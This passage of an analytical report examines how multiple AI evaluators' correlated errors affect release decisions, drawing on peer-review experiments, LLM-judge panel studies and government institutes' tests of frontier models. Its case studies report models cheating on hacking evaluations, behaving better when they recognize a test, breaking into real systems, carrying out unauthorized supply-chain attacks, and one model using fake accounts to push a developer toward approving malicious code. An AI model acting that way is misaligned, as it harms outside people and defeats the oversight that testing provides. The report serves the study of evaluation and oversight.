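The average of *m* fully independent reviewers would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Error correlation *r* | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Upper limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
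| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth fewer than two. Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than either group. Finding a few reviewers who work differently is therefore usually better than adding many who work alike.

This complicates one argument for a single gatekeeper, that it could hold every developer to the same standard. If the gatekeeper also makes all reviewers use the same approved tests, their errors become more correlated. But a central body could instead pay different teams to use different methods, and independent organizations may all choose the same popular test on their own.

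The formula describes the precision of an average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also misses constant errors. If every reviewer underrates every model's danger by the same amount, the correlation could be zero and the average still wrong.

To see what shared errors do to a decision rule, take the three reviewers from the previous section, who each approve a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and block a safe one with probability 0.1. Now suppose that half the time all three share one judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same test, and the rest of the time they judge independently. This makes the error correlation exactly 0.5. Under unanimity, the chance of a wrongful release is

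0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104,

which is 13 times the rate for independent reviewers.

| Rule, with judgement shared half the time | Wrongful release, if the model is dangerous | Wrongful block, if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three may release | 0.344 | 0.051 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| All three must approve | 0.104 | 0.186 |

Every rule's error rates have moved closer to those of a single reviewer, which are 0.2 for wrongful releases and 0.1 for wrongful blocks. This helps unanimity in one respect: false alarms now tend to occur together, so wrongful blocks fall from 0.271 to 0.186. But adding reviewers hardly helps. If ten reviewers must all approve, the chance of a wrongful release falls only from 0.104 to 0.100, while the chance of a wrongful block doubles to 0.376.

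Unanimous approval is also much less reassuring when reviewers share errors. If one model in ten is dangerous and three independent reviewers all approve a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. If the reviewers share their judgement half the time, the chance is 1.4 percent, not far below the 2.4 percent after a single reviewer's approval.

In this example, unanimity is still better than two of three only if a wrongful release is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful block, because sharing halves both the benefit and the cost of the stricter rule. That threshold rises if reviewers share errors mainly on dangerous models, which could happen if those models are the ones that conceal their abilities. If the three reviewers share their judgement half the time on dangerous models and never on safe ones, the threshold is about 46. A second or third veto rarely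 stops a model that has fooled everybody, but it still adds false alarms. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reach the related conclusion that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In that situation, reviewers need a different kind of test more than a stricter rule.

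### Two committees, the same papers

Few institutions check whether a second group of experts would reach the same decision as the first. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning, has done it twice.

In 2014 the conference's organizers split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to both. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

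Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, without telling the reviewers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed about 23 percent of the papers. They would be expected to disagree about 35 percent if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Reviewers could discuss papers within their committee, so some of that unanimity may have come from persuasion.

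Disagreement on this scale is embarrassing for a conference, but it is also a reason to use more reviewers, because errors that differ from person to person average out. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions. Under their model, averaging six reviewers' scores would reduce that share to about a seventh.

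The rest of the variation is what reviewers agree on, and they may agree on something false. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. When the two looked up citations seven years later, they found no correlation with the reviewers' scores among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers. (Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.)

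The committees did worst at picking out rare cases. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced about one match. If only a few models in a hundred are dangerous, two panels could disagree similarly about which ones. Hacking ability is easier to measure than how interesting a paper is, so AI reviewers should do better where they have good tests. The comparison with paper reviewing seems fair where they must guess how criminals would use a model.

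Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if errors are unavoidable, some variation between committees may be good, because it prevents the same kind of paper from losing every time. Variation between AI developers helps prevent wrongful blocks in the same way, but it makes wrongful releases more likely because of the unilateralist's curse.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Human experts often disagree, but language models tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong. Reviewers who use one model to grade another therefore get a poor check on its errors.

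*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

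Both papers show how shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Judges also underrate models better than themselves, because they cannot recognize a correct answer that they would have missed. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. A testing institute that uses an older model to grade a more capable new one might therefore underestimate what the new model can do, which would make release more likely if the test is for dangerous abilities.

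Newer studies measured whole panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

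Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge who disagrees with most people may not be making a mistake. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between four and six independent ones, though this estimate comes from simulated panels, not from tracking particular people.

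Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, increased the panel to 32 models on similar tasks and still found only about two effective votes. The figure depends on the purpose. The same panel was worth 2 to 4 human annotators for reproducing the range of human opinion, and 4 to 6.5 by a measure of how varied its errors were.

Hossain and colleagues compared different kinds of panel on a test in which judges choose the better of two responses. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, leading models from three competing companies.

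| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Combining strong models with weaker ones helped because the two groups make different mistakes, while choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference.

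In some cases, independence still matters less than accuracy. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3 percent of the three leading models. On a second set of comparisons, designed for safety training, the leading models' accuracy fell to 68.0 percent, and the mixed panel did better at 71.3 percent. This suggests that variety helps most on questions that the best models often get wrong. Li and colleagues made panels of five or seven both more varied and slightly more accurate by replacing at most two members, usually removing some of the most accurate models because they duplicated one another. When duplicates remain on a panel, they can outvote a better judge. In a group of 17 models that answer questions about images, the majority overruled a correct answer from the best model on 2.5 percent of the questions. *Hidden Clones*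 (2026) attributes this to errors shared by related models.

The experiment by Li and Hai most resembles a release decision, because their 28 models had to approve or reject each item. The items included computer programs and mathematical solutions, some with planted faults, and the models cast 174,384 votes. Asking the same model several times was nearly useless, since its answers were almost perfectly correlated. The correlation between different families of models was about 0.6, measured on their underlying tendencies, which usually gives a higher figure than a simple correlation of right and wrong answers. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, if each judge is right 80 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many judges is still wrong about 14 percent of the time.

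Li and Hai also tested how much it helps to account for correlation when choosing a voting rule. Always using a majority vote gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals required according to how serious each kind of error is, while assuming reviewers' errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the seriousness of each kind of error, even though accounting for correlation changed the chosen rule in 41 percent of cases.

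All these experiments used questions with known answers. Shared errors in release decisions are much harder to measure, because nobody learns what would have happened if a blocked model had been released. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share. A testing institute could apply the same idea by planting dangerous abilities in models, giving those models to reviewers, and recording which reviewers missed the same abilities.

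### Why searching is different

So far, every reviewer has been estimating the same thing, namely how dangerous a model is. Searching for flaws works differently because one success is enough. Suppose that five teams independently look for a way past a model's safeguards and each has a 20 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67.

A majority vote on whether the flaw exists would work badly here, since the four teams that found nothing would usually outvote the one that found it.

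Search teams also raise false alarms. If each team wrongly reports a serious flaw in 5 percent of sound models, 23 percent of sound models (1 − 0.95⁵) would be flagged by at least one of the five. Suppose the teams examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the flaw. A single team would catch 20 flawed models and wrongly flag 45 sound ones. Five teams would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 204, so three-quarters of the models they flagged would be sound. If any report could block a release, adding teams would wrongly block many more models, so it also requires a better way to judge their reports.

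In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

The same trade-off appears even among reviewers that are close copies of one another. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one language model in three setups to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Accepting a label if either of two setups proposed it found 85 percent of the members of the public, the highest share of any method. Requiring two setups to agree gave the most reliable labels, with 93 percent correct.

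Shared blind spots weaken a search too. If the five teams use the same method half the time, so that they all succeed or all fail together, their chance of finding the flaw falls from 67 to 44 percent, which is still more than twice the chance of one team. The worst cases are flaws that nobody finds, and average correlations can make these look rarer than they are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. The finding rests on only 17 problems, but it is a reason not to conclude that a model has no flaw because many reviewers failed to find one.

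The 2021 NeurIPS experiment shows how little the findings of different human reviewers may overlap. Two committees reviewed the same set of papers, and reviewers could flag any that raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, making 42 in total. If most of the flags were justified, each committee missed about half of the problems they found together, and a third committee would probably have found more. If most were false alarms, the second committee mainly created extra work. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might have helped more than extra reviewers.

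The conference handled serious technical flaws in a way that would suit AI releases. It accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a "fatal flaw". Fatal flaws ruled out four papers that one committee had accepted. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and jointly set conditions for acceptance. One committee's discovery of a flaw prompted a second look but did not by itself decide the outcome.

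For AI models, this second look is easy when a searcher can demonstrate the flaw. Anyone with access to the model can try a reported jailbreak and see whether it works, so having many searchers creates little risk of wrongful blocks. A report that a model "might help an amateur build a weapon" is much harder to check, because several experts could read the same transcript and disagree. Those reports need a few skilled judges who have looked at different evidence and who each write down a verdict before hearing the others'.

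## What happened when several institutes tested the same models

Since 2024, the British and American testing institutes have examined many of the same AI models, as have private evaluators in some cases. The institutes have often published joint reports, which leaves few separate verdicts to compare. It is easier to trace what the extra testers found and what developers did about it.

### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

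The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share research, access and staff. According to AISI, by the end of that year they had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science of testing as too young to certify that a model is safe, and set out three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two trying to bring out more of the model's abilities by hand. The deepest level can take several weeks and may include trials that measure whether the model helps people do better at a dangerous task.

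This saves time, but as AISI itself pointed out, a danger that the automated tests miss may never reach the experts. Two institutes that start with similar automated tests could both miss the same danger.

The international network of government institutes later ran joint exercises that focused more on methods than on scores. In one that AISI described in July 2025, Singapore's institute led work in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led work on hacking. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Participants also checked how well language models could judge the agents' behavior.

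Small choices in how a test is run can change a score a great deal. AISI's list of such choices includes the wording of the prompt, the model's settings, the software tools it can use, and whether the testers have got past its safeguards. Two institutes can also seem to disagree badly, though neither has made a mistake, because they allow different numbers of attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of hacking task 30 percent of the time, an institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 30 percent. An institute that allows five, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report about 83 percent.

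Joint exercises help institutes notice differences like this. Adopting a common method would make their results easier to compare, but the institutes would also be more likely to make the same errors.

### Attacks on Anthropic's safeguards

The clearest example of outside testing leading to changes is CAISI and AISI's work on Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary testing, including tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

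The institutes had unusually deep access. They received early versions of the classifiers, models with protection ranging from none to full, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. They also received internal documents about how the defences worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. At critical times, the teams were in touch daily. Anthropic concluded that one-off tests are useful but that testers need a longer relationship with the developer to find complicated flaws.

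The testers found several ways around the defences before and after release, including universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned part of the system because fixing only that attack would have left similar ones possible. It reports changes to safeguards but does not mention delaying or cancelling a release. This is the company's own account, but it is fairly credible because it admits that the defences had serious weaknesses.

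The institutes were searching for flaws, and this went as one would hope, because an attack can be shown to work without the institutes having to agree. However, Anthropic credits the discoveries to government testers in general and does not say which institute made which. Knowing how many flaws were found by more than one institute would help estimate how many remain undiscovered. If two institutes had each found ten flaws and five were the same, they would have found 15 between them. A standard estimate would put the total at 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, leaving about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Teams that use similar methods tend to find the same easy flaws, so more would remain undiscovered than the estimate suggests.

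Anthropic also pays members of the public who report flaws. It says these paid programs bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks. This difference in what they find is a better reason to use several kinds of tester than the larger number of testers.

### Similar findings, opposite releases

AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so no third country could check its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.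 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI cautioned that the test was limited because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack a factory.

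These published findings cannot have caused Anthropic to withhold the model, because Anthropic had announced that decision six days earlier, along with limited access for selected partners under Project Glasswing. AISI may have told the company about its results sooner. The report clearly gave outsiders a reason to believe a claim that was also good publicity for Anthropic.

Kimi K3 differed because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had already set a date for publishing the weights. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested it together. Given a foothold in the network, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. It was much weaker at the harder skill of turning software flaws into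 full control of a program. Leading American models succeeded at 20 of 41 such tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded at none, according to The Decoder.

Moonshot then published its model's weights for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic withheld its model. Yet AISI had drawn almost the same conclusion about both models: each could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

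The difference between three successes and one is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two equally capable models had four successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of at least two about 58 percent of the time. The 41 harder tasks are the stronger reason to treat the models differently, because the gap there between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is too large to be luck. A news report about "completing the range" would make Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview sound more alike than they are.

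The British and American teams probably searched better by working together, but readers got one verdict when they might have had two. If the teams disagreed about how worrying the results were, they settled it before publishing the joint report, so no one else could learn from their disagreement.

### How much computing a tester allows

AI agents produce text and commands in small pieces called tokens. Tokens cost money, so testers usually cap how many a model can use in each attempt. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising these caps changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast AI seems to be improving. Earlier that year, AISI and the security company Irregular had found that testers need high caps to understand what recent models can do.

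The Mythos Preview tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 shorter tasks that it used to compare open-weight and closed models. The lower limit may have been reasonable because shorter tasks need fewer tokens, but a hostile government would not stop after 2.5 million tokens if it were close to breaking into something valuable.

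If five institutes share the same low spending cap, all five will underestimate the model. The best remedy is for at least one tester to spend much more than the others, which may be hard for CAISI on its much smaller budget.

Too few attempts can also mislead reviewers. Suppose Kimi K3's true chance of completing The Last Ones is 10 percent on each attempt. An institute that tried five times would see no success 59 percent of the time. Two institutes that each tried five times independently would both see no success 35 percent of the time, and might announce with some confidence that the model could not do it.

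Scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a model's skill at exploiting the test. Reading the records of what a model did helps to distinguish cheating from hacking ability, but it takes a lot of staff time.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to do so.

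The rating delayed and restricted the release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, so the rating did not cause all of the delay. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task, and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

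OpenAI defined "Critical", applied the definition to its own model, and judged its own safeguards good enough. Outside tests of the rating are therefore valuable, and two are public.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. But OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. This disagreement matters because both routes to the "Critical" level require success against well-protected systems. Someone who had read only Irregular's assessment might reasonably have rated Astra one level lower. The most likely explanation is that the targets differed, since "hardened" has no standard meaning. The amount of computing power and expert help may also have differed.

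AISI's test came much later. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models had broken into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The tested versions lacked the safeguards that restrict hacking, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can make them do.

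*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. A tester who stopped each run after 24 hours would have seen GPT-6 Astra fail in at least half of its runs.

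Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real company in some ways. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the network was smaller than usual, no security team was on duty, and a configuration error let the models reach some internal resources that AISI had meant to keep from them. Irregular's tests of evading detection give a little evidence of how the models might do against a security team. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, so the newer model was not noticeably better at hiding, though it was much better at getting in.

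The two sets of results also show that how models compare depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. On Irregular's network attack simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent, which makes them look nearly equal. On Zero Energy, one always failed and the other always succeeded. Five institutes using only the easier test would probably have agreed that little had changed.

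AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating for both models, but there is no sign that the results affected either release. GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months when AISI published. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17 with a "Critical" rating. The four days between testing and release would have been enough for OpenAI to react to a serious surprise, but AISI's results agreed with OpenAI's own view and gave it no new reason to wait.

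| Model | Simulated network | Successful attacks | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Withheld it from the public |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, weakly defended | 1 of 10 | Published the weights |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | 11 of 11 completed runs | Released it, with limits on advanced hacking work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | 12 of 12 | Released it with the same "Critical" rating |

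The models that did best on the harder test reached the public, while the one that finished the easier test three times in ten did not. Releasing the stronger models could be sensible if OpenAI's safeguards are strong, because customers would then get much less hacking help than AISI did. It could also mean developers became used to a level of danger that had alarmed them in April. The test results alone don't show which explanation is right, because AISI ran these tests with the safeguards off.

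AISI and OpenAI seem to have disagreed in public about how well GPT-6 Astra respects security limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that it did so better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one OpenAI test, which tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did. On September 28, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

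Both findings could be correct, because a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation and still behave badly in another. On September 9, OpenAI had already added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI's result is a good argument for having a second reviewer who designs different tests, but it arrived 25 days after the release.

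### Agreeing for different reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a public comparison of two judgements based on the same evidence. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned goals. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehavior.

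Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

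A vote would count both positions as "low risk", but they have different implications for the next model. If current models are safe because of good training, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too. But if they are safe because they are not yet capable of doing great harm, that reason for reassurance disappears as models improve.

Doubt about whether a company's methods would detect a high risk is just as important. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high before reading the company's risk report. When the risk is low, the company's methods correctly report this 95 percent of the time. If they would also detect a high risk 90 percent of the time, a report of low risk should reduce the reviewer's estimate to about 1.2 percent. If they would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should barely change, falling to about 8.6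 percent.

METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as fairly lightweight. The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would probably have been more reassured, so some apparent disagreements between reviewers may come from differences in access.

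Two further assessments in November covered a different risk, that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. METR had much more access this time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Outsiders can therefore see that the two organizations interpreted the evidence differently, but they cannot tell which interpretation is better.

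Access before a release can be much more limited. METR (2026) had 10 business days to query Claude Opus 5.5 for its September test and used five tasks. It described the result as preliminary.

### When testing does harm

Testers need to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and this can endanger people outside the test. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents in AISI's hacking tests took actions against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, ended the tests and disclosed the actions in its *Incident Report*.

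The agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

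AISI's own choices contributed. Out-Law reported that AISI had switched off some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. These choices are defensible in a test of maximum ability. Testing a model without internet access may not reveal what it could do online, and a long list of prohibitions might hide its worst behavior.

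Other testers had similar accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems. In all four, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so one supplier's mistake affected several tests.

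Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows how an outside reviewer can be useful even before examining anything. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. While preparing records for METR to review, Anthropic noticed a set that the scan had missed and found the fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

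The danger grows with the number of testers. If each institute's tests of a new model had a hypothetical 10 percent chance of affecting someone outside the institute, five institutes testing separately would have a 41 percent chance of causing at least one incident. The unilateralist's curse involves the same arithmetic, although nobody here intends to release anything. The added risk is a reason to limit which testers handle models without safeguards, even if many others test the version with safeguards.

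AISI said on October 1 that it had made its testing environment more secure but still had work to do. The simplest protection is to cut off the internet, and Zero Energy had no connection. But this makes the tests less realistic, and a capable model may recognize them as tests more easily.

This kind of recognition may already be affecting results. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it may not if the models recognized the tests.

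### What the published record can reveal about shared errors

The cases show several ways reviewers could make the same mistakes, such as using low token budgets, using tests that are too easy, or being misled by models that behave well when watched. But they cannot show how strongly reviewers' errors are correlated, so they don't provide what the formula for correlated errors needs to calculate an effective number of institutes.

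It is hard to tell from agreement alone whether two institutes make the same mistakes, because they may agree when both are right. Two institutes that are each right about 90 percent of models will agree on 82 percent of them if their errors are independent, and on 91 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. To distinguish these cases reliably, a researcher would need separate verdicts from both institutes on about 120 models, and would also have to know that each institute was right 90 percent of the time. CAISI had done only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, and only some of them covered models that AISI also tested.

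Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose two institutes assess 50 models, agree about 40 and disagree about 10. If they publish 30 of the agreements and one of the disagreements, the published disagreement rate will be about 3 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Institutes may understandably keep a disagreement private because it involves classified information or a developer's secrets, or because they rely on developers' goodwill for access. Joint reports have a similar effect even when nobody is hiding anything, because colleagues normally settle their differences before they publish.

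OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating three months before AISI published results that supported it. Knowing the rating could hardly have changed whether the model broke into Zero Energy, but it could more easily have affected which test AISI chose to run or how it described the result.

The public disagreements were mostly about interpretation: what counts as a hardened target, whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, why the risk is low, and why a newer model behaves better. Nobody publicly disputed whether a particular attack had worked. There are so few cases that this pattern may only reflect what people chose to publish, but it fits the distinction between searching and judging.

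A more useful record would include what each reviewer thought before hearing from the others. METR came close in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see which objections Anthropic's changes addressed, and that METR's first verdict was less favorable than the final version alone might have suggested.

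## How reviewers lose their independence

METR depends on Anthropic for the evidence it reviews, yet its first published verdict was less favorable to the company than its second. Reviewers in a similar position often behave worse. A reviewer is captured when it comes to serve the party it reviews, or some other interest, instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. An auditor may want to keep a client, and a civil servant may hope for a job at the company she is testing. Having many reviewers protects against some of these pressures and creates others.

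### Winning over one reviewer or several

A single public gatekeeper is a single target for everyone who wants to influence release decisions. Companies can lobby it, a president can replace its director, and laboratories can hire away its best testers. Such pressure is harder for outsiders to notice if the gatekeeper works in secret, which is one reason to worry about the US government's unpublished framework for testing models.

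Reviewers sometimes lose their independence to the government's own interests. After Britain nationalized its telephone service in 1912, the Treasury used it as a source of revenue, the network went without investment until the 1960s, and customers put up with poor service and long waiting lists (Aubert and Laffont, 2000, *Multiregulation in developing countries*).

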